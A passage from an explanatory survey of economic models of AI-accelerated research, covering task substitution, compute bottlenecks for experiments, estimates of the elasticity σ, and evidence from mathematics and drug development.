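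*GATE* also lets its users assume either that everyone whose tasks AI takes over moves to other tasks at once, or that nobody does. At σ = 0.61, the model's standard value, the laboratory's research effort rises 4.7-fold if everyone moves and 2.6-fold if nobody does. In the second case, the 50 people who stay on automated tasks add almost nothing to the work of 1,900 AI researchers. Davidson's model assumes that everyone moves immediately, which Davidson lists as a limitation. This seems a fair approximation for programmers who already do a bit of everything, but a chemist can't immediately take over a statistician's work.

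Despite this detail, *GATE* doesn't apply its task formula to research. Progress in hardware and software depends on total research spending, regardless of whether people or AI do the work. AI therefore speeds up research only by making the economy more productive, which leaves more to invest. This could be a serious omission if AI automates research earlier than other work. The paper suggests lowering λ to represent human bottlenecks, but a constant λ can't represent those bottlenecks easing as AI takes over more tasks. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying general patterns and considers its numerical predictions much less reliable.

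### Fixed staff and computing power

Tadepalli's model matches the example most closely, since the laboratory can't add people or chips and only decides who does what. If a is below X/(L+X), the best plan is to put all the AI on the tasks it can do and all the people on the rest. R then follows the formula of Aghion and colleagues, with AI labour X in place of the machines K, as in the table above. If a is above X/(L+X), R is L + X.

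In the example, the threshold is 1,900/2,000, or 95%. With σ = 0.5, research effort changes as follows when the same AI labour can cover more tasks:

| Automated share | R | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 | 3.8-fold |
| 75% | 1,086 | 10.9-fold |
| 90% | 1,900 | 19-fold |
| 95% or more | 2,000 | 20-fold |

At 95% automation, every task gets the same amount of work whether people or AI do it. Above 95%, the AI alone would be spread too thinly across the automated tasks, so some staff return to help with them. The simple sum L + X therefore becomes correct somewhat before full automation. But the threshold rises with the amount of AI, and with 9,900 AI researchers it would be 99%.

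Raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 75% nearly triples R, while doubling the amount of AI labour at 50% adds less than 3%. At 95%, the AI already covers enough tasks, so only more AI labour helps. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, over which the increase at 50% automation varies from 2-fold to 7-fold.

It is reasonable to assume that an AI company's staff and chips are fixed over a few months, because training researchers and building data centres both take longer. Over several years, Jones's version, in which the laboratory can change what it buys, is more realistic. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so its results show what extra thinking alone could achieve.

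### Whether quantity can replace quality

All these formulas measure AI labour in researcher-equivalents. If an AI system does a tenth as much useful work as a person, ten copies count as one researcher. Tadepalli objects that this can't be right for research as a whole. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The duplication exponent λ doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the benefit of a large total effort regardless of whether the effort comes from Radford or from students.

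The objection is strongest for work that depends on a rare insight. It is weaker where good answers are easy to recognise, because a laboratory can then collect thousands of attempts and keep the best one. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and selecting the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

One way to adjust the formulas is to give quality an exponent, so that N AI researchers of quality q count as N·q^m. *GATE* does this for tasks that are slightly too hard for the best available model. It defines quality as the computing power used to train the model, as a fraction of what the task normally requires, and sets m between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a model that had a tenth of the required training needs 100 times as much computing power to do the task. Chips that could supply 1,900 researchers for an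 easier task would supply 19 for this one.

An exponent makes weak researchers less valuable, but enough of them can still replace a strong one. *GATE* rules this out with a separate limit on how far extra computing power can make up for too little training. In the paper's example, the limit is a factor of 100, so with m = 2, no number of copies can do a task that needs more than ten times the available training. The paper bases the limit on evidence that most individual techniques, such as repeated sampling, can make up for at most a 10- to 100-fold difference.

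The exchange rate between quality and quantity matters because AI labour may be so plentiful. Under Davidson's best guesses, by the time someone trains an AI that can do every cognitive task, there will be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it, compared with the tens of thousands of people doing similar software research in 2023. If that computing power could instead run a less capable model for longer, full automation would come sooner. Including this possibility brings Davidson's best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years.

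Tadepalli's own solution is a threshold for each task. AI below the threshold can't do the task at all, while quality and quantity are interchangeable for AI above it. A million students could then do all of the routine coding and still contribute nothing to choosing a research direction. This answers the objection for research as a whole, but Tadepalli acknowledges that the objection still applies within each task.

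The model works least well for AI that is better than people. Suppose AI becomes twice as good at all the tasks it already does, including deciding which experiments to run. In the example with σ = 0.5, the model counts this as twice as much AI labour, which raises R by less than 3%. In a real laboratory, better decisions would also make everyone else's work more valuable, because people would spend less time on experiments that were never going to work. The model can't represent this effect, and Tadepalli notes that it leaves out an acceleration driven by superhuman research taste. Thresholds are therefore a good description of AI that can't yet do some of the work, but they probably understate the effect of AI that does some of it much better than any person.

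### Discoveries within AI's reach

Cunningham and Shetty divide up the discoveries instead of the tasks. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If h is the share of discoveries within AI's reach, the share that nobody has found yet is

h·e^(−(H+M)) + (1−h)·e^(−H)

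where H and M are the total search effort so far by people and by AI. Both kinds of effort reduce the first term, but only human effort reduces the second.

Suppose that a laboratory's 100 people find 10% of the remaining discoveries each year. The laboratory then adds AI that searches 19 times as fast as its staff but can reach only half of the discoveries. In the first year, people and AI together find 49% of the remaining discoveries. They find 19% of the remainder in the second year, 11% in the third and 10% in the fourth, which is what the people would have managed alone. The laboratory still benefits from the early discoveries, but AI no longer speeds up its research. In the task models, by contrast, research effort stays 3.8 times as high for as long as the laboratory has its AI.

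This is a different reason to doubt that AI researchers can be counted as extra people. Here, one AI agent may be worth as much as one person for a week, but two agents are worth less than two people because they compete for the same easy discoveries. The value of an agent also depends on who has already worked on the problem. An agent can improve a program a lot if only people have worked on it before, but far less if another agent has just finished.

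The best plan is therefore to spend money on AI first and then on people. If AI can reach half of all discoveries and finds those 19 times as fast per dollar as people do, it should find about 94% of them before the laboratory switches to paying people. A more capable model can reach more discoveries, so its release restarts the process and causes a jump in progress. Cunningham and Shetty expect frequent releases to merge these jumps into fairly smooth progress.

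Their model fits the usual law of motion if A is defined as (−ln U)^(1/β), where U is the share of discoveries not yet made. With people alone, −ln U equals H, so A grows in proportion to H^(1/β), as in Jones's 1995 model once H has been adjusted for duplicated work. AI breaks this pattern because each extra unit of AI effort has a smaller percentage effect than the last. The technology level alone is then not enough to predict progress. Two laboratories with the same A could have very different prospects if only one had used up its easy discoveries.

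The evidence for the model comes mostly from attempts to make AI training more efficient. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. In a public competition to train such a model as fast as possible, two of the improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented, had saved 21%.

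These examples show that agents could find real improvements that experts had missed, though the improvements tended to be shallow. They are weaker evidence that the agents had run out of things to find. Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's contribution at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. Their examples also describe the agents of early 2026, and the model predicts that later ones will reach further.

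In the model, AI labour is plentiful. Tadepalli criticises this assumption because it leaves out the cost of running AI. The model also assumes that a discovery never makes new ones possible, although Cunningham and Shetty say that in practice human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. If one new method makes a hundred small improvements possible, AI will be useful for much longer than in the example.

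Whether a model should divide up tasks or discoveries depends on how a laboratory uses its AI. The apple-picking formula suits agents that work alone on problems with a clear score, such as making a program faster. It fits drug development badly because human and AI labour depend on each other there, and a molecule designed by an AI isn't a useful discovery until people have tested it. A formula with separate tasks and a low σ fits drug development better. AI companies use AI in both ways. Cunningham and Shetty expect independent work by agents to matter more in the long run, but they don't know which use mattered more in early 2026.

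## Computing power for experiments as a further input

An AI researcher that designs a new training method still has to test it, usually by training a model with it. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews about a future with abundant AI labour, most of the researchers interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments already had to wait for computing power.

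Tadepalli leaves this input out, and Davidson's larger model treats it as a fixed share of tasks. The more common approach gives it a place of its own in the CES function:

R = [γ·E^θ + (1−γ)·L^θ]^(1/θ)

Here E is experiment compute, L is total research labour, both human and AI, and γ is the weight on experiments. As before, σ = 1/(1−θ), but it now measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. If σ is high, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips by designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, a given amount of experiment compute puts a ceiling on research effort, even when AI can do everything a human researcher does.

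### Estimating σ from laboratory budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and 11 of them are for DeepMind. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. A company that keeps its costs down should respond according to

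ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/v) + constant

where w is the wage and v is the price of computing power. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the amount of computing power per employee should rise by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu allow each company its own constant and assume that AI did none of the research labour before 2025.

Their estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Besiroglu and colleagues found values close to 1 in computer vision.

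However, researchers may learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment that was large in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore also try counting experiments near the size of the company's best models. They replace E with x·E/T, where T is the computing power used to train those models. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs, so x is 1,000 if a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that research requires people and large experiments in fixed proportions.

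The same spending pattern produces both results. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. Each unit of computing power was getting cheaper, so the growing share suggests that they were using it in place of people, which puts σ above 1. But training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with people and puts σ below 1.

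Research compute is the weakest part of the data because companies rarely publish it. The Information, a news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply this ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but fixed, the error would change only the constant in the equation, not σ. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

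This assumption is especially awkward for the frontier-scale version. If E is always a third of T, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. If σ were also zero, a company would have had no reason to hire, because new staff would have had no experiments to run. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's own figures as showing that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled each year from 2022 to 2024. Either the number of experiments changed, or σ is above zero and extra staff are useful even without more experiments.

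The estimate with raw computing power also has problems. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these alternatives as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters most for their question. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. The study covers only four companies and has no independent measure of research compute, and much of the variation in its data reflects the growth of training runs over time. It is therefore better evidence that the unit of measurement matters than for any particular value of σ.

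### How laboratories divide their computing power

More recent evidence suggests that experiments use much more computing power than the one-to-three ratio implies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares total spending on R&D compute with the cost of the final training runs of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
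|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Estimates of the cost of their training runs are highly uncertain.

By this count, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. The one-to-three ratio is probably based on a broader definition of training, which includes many runs that never led to a released model. The nine dollars also cover generating synthetic data and training models that the company never released, so not all of the money went to experiments. Because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the spending.

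AI companies also have to divide their chips between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Budgets have grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

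AI labour now also competes with experiments for chips. As Cunningham and colleagues report, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't disclose the share itself, so it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%. If AI labour had only become cheaper and σ were below 1, OpenAI would have spent a smaller share on it. The increase therefore suggests either that AI labour can replace experiments fairly easily or, more likely, that AI had become able to do new tasks.

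### What σ means for acceleration

Whitfill and Wu ask what happens once AI can fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In the notation used here, progress keeps accelerating under these conditions:

| Substitution between labour and experiments | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
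|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | r·(1−γ) > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, extra labour is enough by itself as long as research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If σ is 1, extra labour still helps without limit, but only in proportion to its weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put γ at about two thirds, based on the share of research money that OpenAI spends on computing power. The returns to research, r, would then have to be above 3, and all their estimates of r are lower.

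If σ is below 1, research effort stops rising once experiments become the bottleneck. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A rises. But in that case a constant number of human researchers would already have produced accelerating progress, and Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

Depending on how experiments are counted, their estimate is either 2.58, which leaves self-sustaining acceleration possible, or about zero, which all but rules it out.

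### Getting more from each experiment

The conditions above hold the number of experiments fixed. Davidson (2025) argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that abundant AI labour would change this number. AI researchers could choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make the code more efficient and learn more from small runs.

Better selection of experiments can only help so much. If one experiment in ten currently leads to an improvement, perfect foresight would produce ten times as many improvements from the same chips. Progress could increase by more than that only if the improvements also got bigger. Learning from smaller runs could help more. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a laboratory that can get the same information from runs a hundredth of the size has 100 times as many useful experiments. This factor makes no difference to their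 results if it stays constant, but it would ease the bottleneck if it rose as AI improved.

Davidson's most important point is that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If a laboratory needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Suppose that both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers rise in proportion to A. When A doubles, both inputs double, so R doubles too, whatever σ is. The law of motion becomes

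Ȧ = δ′ · A^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ′ is a new constant, and progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1. This is the same condition as for σ above 1, even if labour and experiments are poor substitutes.

If algorithms improve experiments less than they improve AI labour, the result lies in between. Suppose the number of experiments rises in proportion to A^p, with p between 0 and 1. For any σ below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits progress, and the condition becomes r > 1/p. If p is 0.5, r has to be above 2. If p is 0, no value of r meets the condition, which is Whitfill and Wu's result.

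This is a reason not to rely on the CES function alone. It describes how inputs combine at one moment, while acceleration depends on how ideas accumulate and make the same chips more useful over time. A simpler alternative multiplies labour, experiments and accumulated ideas together, each raised to its own power. This fixes σ at 1, and the uncertainty is then about how strongly better algorithms improve each input. Nobody has measured this effect well either, but it is closer to what people disagree about.

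A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. If a laboratory uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, its experiments have to become more ambitious at the same rate, and their number stays the same. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can run fewer such experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. A commenter on the post objects that an individual company could still have kept up its number of experiments, each at, say, 0.1% of the size of its largest run. A laboratory with fixed hardware could also stop making its models more ambitious for a while and use its better algorithms to run more experiments.

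### How low a ceiling is plausible

Researchers at Epoch AI had argued for a bottleneck using an estimate from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval found a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital. Davidson works out what such values would mean for AI research. The table extends this calculation to the other estimates, assuming that labour and experiments start out equally important (γ = 0.5) and only labour increases.

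| σ | Where it comes from | R after 100× labour | R after 1,000,000× labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw computing power | 35 | about 320,000 | none |
| 1 | Davidson's upper value | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | Davidson's lower value | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | US manufacturing | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier-scale experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible because an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could do so much to improve experiments. This is the main reason for preferring a σ between 0.83 and 1. It is more an intuition about the limit than evidence about σ, although conversations with AI researchers informed it.

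There are also good reasons to doubt that estimates from manufacturing apply. They come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while the argument about AI involves changes of many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. They also mostly cover short periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines for them, but it can reorganise over time. AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory within days.

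Within Davidson's range, the bottleneck matters much more as labour grows. A hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 6 at one end of the range and by 10 at the other, while a millionfold increase multiplies it by 24 or 1,000. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year, but describes the argument as hastily written.

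Another reader of the post gives a strong argument against a low σ in a comment. Computing power for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown only about 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and extra chips should now be nearly worthless. Davidson accepts this as evidence against a low σ for raw computing power, but thinks it is weaker evidence if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less.

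### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Whether small experiments can replace large ones depends partly on whether an improvement has the same effect at every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find that the effects of the most important improvements vary with size. An earlier estimate was that the algorithmic efficiency of language models had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model and removed its improvements one at a time to measure how much computing power each had saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested saved a factor of 7.9, and the total was less than 100 even with generous allowances for those they couldn't test.

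They then trained models of different sizes, using both the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. For a training run of about 10²² calculations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that the switch to early transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. The total gain is 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

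The figure of 352 is less certain than the basic pattern. It was extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how the LSTM's performance improves with size.

If the pattern holds, A depends on the scale of training as well as on the algorithms. Some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from the same few ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grew. If training compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too, regardless of how many AI researchers a laboratory had. Finding new ideas would also be harder, because a method that greatly improves large models may show little benefit in a small test. This weakens the argument that laboratories can rely on extrapolating from smaller runs.

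Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms (higher A) help until A reaches T, and after that only more training compute (higher T) does. But they suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many academic groups already do.

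Some evidence suggests that useful ideas don't always require large experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in the training of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the computing power used to train GPT-2. That half may not account for half of the progress, however, because Gundlach and colleagues trace much of the progress to two changes. Among the improvements that took substantial resources, the requirements doubled every year.

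### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that historical data can't settle the question and that researchers should run experiments. One experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. Another would test whether improvements from small training runs also work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford to do this at the frontier.

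No published study has yet varied labour and experiment compute separately in this way. The closest work uses AI agents:

- *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which researchers can change an agent's budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, while keeping the rest of the setup the same.
- *TasteVal* (2026) instead fixes the budget at 40 hours on one chip and tests how well an AI chooses its experiments. A separate agent writes the code.
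- *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares 312 runs by coding agents. With the same agent and model, runs that used more computing power tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55). But nobody assigned the amounts at random, and an agent may simply have kept going because its search was going well.
- METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how far agents could speed up the training of a small language model as their spending rose. Progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Since the spending covered both the agents and their experiments, the result doesn't show which of the two ran short.

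Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly assign labour and computing power to teams, using AI labour to keep the cost down. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

The survey would help to estimate γ but would reveal little about σ. If labour and experiments start out equally important, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% with σ = 0.5, by 41% with σ = 1 and by 47% with σ = 2.58. Few managers could tell these increases apart. With 100 times as much labour, research effort is multiplied by 2, 10 and 35 respectively. A company could not hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents while keeping its budget for experiments fixed.

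## How strongly unautomated tasks hold research back

Tasks that AI can't do can slow a laboratory down even if it has unlimited chips. How much depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Jones sets at 0.5, Tadepalli at 0.61 and Davidson at 2/3. If unlimited AI does half of the tasks and all the staff move to the other half, these values imply that research can become at most 4, 6 and 8 times as fast, respectively. The main direct evidence for a value in this range comes from a study of human teams. The other evidence is what happened when earlier machines transformed parts of research.

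### Evidence from research teams

In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), Ahmadpoor and Jones used 24 million research papers and 3.9 million US patents to study how people of different ability combine. Many researchers publish with different colleagues and sometimes alone, which let the pair estimate how many citations each person's work typically attracts. They then looked for the kind of average of team members' individual estimates that best predicts how well their joint work does, after allowing for the general advantage of working in a team.

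Suppose one person's work typically gets 90 citations and another's gets 10. The arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. If their joint papers tend to get about 18 citations, matching the harmonic mean, then θ is −1, σ is 0.5, and the weaker member matters more than the stronger one. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

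This is decent evidence that σ is below 1 when people work together, but applying it to AI requires assuming that each team member does a different task and that a weak machine holds up a project as much as a weak colleague does. The estimate also comes from ordinary differences between researchers, while forecasts apply it to AI that does thousands of times as much work as a person.

The estimate of 0.5 for σ could be too low or too high. A well-known scientist may give little time to a paper with a student, and the paper then does worse than the scientist's usual work even if the scientist could have made up for the student's weaknesses. This would make σ look lower than it is. But a harmonic mean can also arise when σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law. If weaker researchers compensate by taking longer over their part, the true σ is below 0.5.

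### What earlier machines did to research

Jones also argues from history. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take a lifetime by hand and takes a minute by computer, yet economists don't understand the economy thousands of times better than they used to. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones makes the same argument about telescopes and microscopes, which improved human sight almost without limit and are central to their fields. Astronomers still struggle with dark matter, and biologists with many diseases.

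How much this reveals about σ depends on how important the task was initially. The table, calculated with the same formula as Jones's limits, shows how much faster research becomes when a machine makes one task free and the laboratory spends the savings on the others.

| Task's original share of research spending | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
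| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

The effect of a tool for a narrow task therefore provides almost no evidence about σ. If predicting protein shapes had taken up 5% of spending on drug discovery, AlphaFold could not have produced a tenfold acceleration at any of these values of σ. Its effect on the whole field has been modest, as one would expect even if the bottlenecks were weak.

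Statistical software is a better test, because data analysis makes up a large share of what economists do. If that share was a quarter before computers, a σ of 0.9 implies that software made research 18 times faster, and hardly anyone would claim to have noticed that. The 4.2-fold acceleration implied by a σ of 0.8 is much harder to rule out. Jones admits that it is unclear how to measure progress in economics. Ideas may also have become harder to find over the same period, which would hide part of the benefit.

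New human tasks, as in Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, could also explain the missing acceleration. A faster way to analyse particle collisions makes it worthwhile to build a detector that records more of them, and people have to design and calibrate that detector. The automated share, a, then rises less than it would if the tasks had stayed the same, and progress can be modest even if σ is fairly high. An estimate of σ from such a case will be too low if it leaves out the new tasks.

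Forecasts depend heavily on whether the list of research tasks is fixed. If it is, AI eventually takes over the last task and the bottleneck disappears. If every new tool brings new work for people, the bottleneck may never disappear. But AI might do much of the new work it creates, whereas a telescope can do none of it, so forecasts based on the history of earlier machines are probably too pessimistic.

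Another quick test from Jones is whether failure at one critical task ruins the whole project. A rocket without an engine doesn't fly, however good its other parts are. Such a failure rules out a σ above 1, but it doesn't distinguish strong bottlenecks from weak ones. When σ = 1, research effort is also zero if any input is zero. But as long as every input is above zero, increasing any one of them can raise research effort without limit.

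### Better search and human judgment

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes research as a search through enormous numbers of possible combinations. The search has four stages: choosing a question, generating ideas, designing something to try, and testing it. AI helps by predicting which combinations are worth trying. For example, GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, learned from the known stable materials and suggested about ten times as many new ones.

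People tend to search close to what they already know. In the talk, Jones cites a 2025 study by Hill and colleagues that found that papers do worse the further researchers move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. A language model is trained on text from almost every field, so it may be better than people at combining ideas from distant ones.

Agrawal and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for judgment, meaning the ability to see what matters about a situation, both practically and ethically. It includes weighing conflicting aims, drawing analogies and guessing at causes. They think judgment matters most where data are scarce. Biology has large databases that AI can learn from, and AlphaFold strongly aids design there. Physics has few anomalies, or observations that existing theories can't explain, so a new theory has to start from very little.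 AI tools for choosing questions are also less developed than tools for design. They assume in their model that human judgment will still be needed over the next ten years or so, but they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it.

Their formula multiplies the productivities of the four stages. In the notation used here,

Ȧ/A = q₁ · q₂ · q₃ · q₄ · L

where L is the number of scientists and each q is the productivity of one stage. This is the law of motion with λ = 1 and β = 0. Although Agrawal and colleagues emphasise bottlenecks, the formula is very optimistic about partial improvements. If AI makes the design stage ten times as productive, progress becomes ten times as fast. In Jones's model with σ = 0.5, the same improvement to a quarter of the work makes it only 1.45 times as fast.

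Each formula suits a different kind of improvement. If AI designs ten times as many molecules but the laboratory can't test any more than before, most will be left waiting for tests, and Jones's formula is more accurate. If AI designs molecules that are ten times as likely to work, the same number of tests produces ten times as many drugs, and multiplying is right. But better designs stop helping once nearly every candidate works.

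### Mathematics and drug development

In September 2025 Jones predicted that very capable AI could speed up a field enormously if thinking makes up nearly all of its tasks, as in pure mathematics. The gains might be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work. The prediction about mathematics came true within about a year.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The annual rate was therefore at least 70 times the earlier average. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, fell in November to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude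 models.

The largest batch of results came from OpenAI on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total is at most about $11,000 per result, which would pay for very little of a mathematician's time.

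The speed-up in mathematics doesn't establish that the field has weak bottlenecks and a high σ. Once a problem has been stated, AI can now sometimes do everything from finding the idea to writing out the proof, and σ makes no difference when machines do all the tasks. Even if people still did some of the work, we couldn't work out σ from the speed-up alone. In Jones's model, a 70-fold acceleration is possible with σ = 0.5 if the tasks left to people made up no more than 12% of the original cost, and with σ = 0.8 if they made up no more than 43%. Some of the acceleration presumably also came from spending more on computing, which the formula treats separately.

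The results do count against a simple division between data-rich and data-poor fields, because nobody had a collection of solutions to famous unsolved problems from which AI could learn. But mathematics does have a quick way to check an answer. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the OpenAI results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Quick checking lets AI try many approaches and keep the one that works. In drug development, it can take years to find out whether an idea was right.

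How far AI has automated mathematics also depends on what counts as progress. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the OpenAI results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some practical. Reading and absorbing proofs is an essential task if A measures understanding, and people still do it no faster than before. Aaronson notes that people could hand this task to AI too.

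Good questions may also run out. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI is using up the supply of fruitful open problems and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions. The number of famous problems solved can't keep rising at the 2026 rate for long, since the remaining 68 in the top 100 would be gone in little more than a year.

Counts can also mislead in quieter periods. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone noticing.

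Much of the work of developing a cancer drug can't be done on a computer. As Jones describes it, researchers first identify a mutation and the protein it affects. They need to know the protein's shape, but also the chemical changes made after the cell has built it, which affect what it does and take specialised equipment to measure. They then look for a compound that blocks the process without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people.

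Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that designing one drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Hassabis has a stake in the technology, and Agrawal and colleagues caution that optimistic timelines help the heads of AI companies raise money. The speedup also depends on what the ten years include. Suppose that finding and designing a molecule takes four years, and trials and approval take six. Cutting the first part to a month would still leave just over six years, so the drug would arrive only 1.6 times as fast. The number of successful drugs could rise by more than that if AI's candidates failed less often in trials.

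The contrast between the two fields supports Jones's emphasis on the share of tasks that AI can do, but is much weaker evidence about σ. Jones recommends estimating σ experimentally, by varying how much work goes into each task within a field and measuring the effect on the result. This would be fairly easy in mathematics or software, where AI agents can do extra work on any one task, but much more expensive in drug development.

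### From single fields to the whole economy

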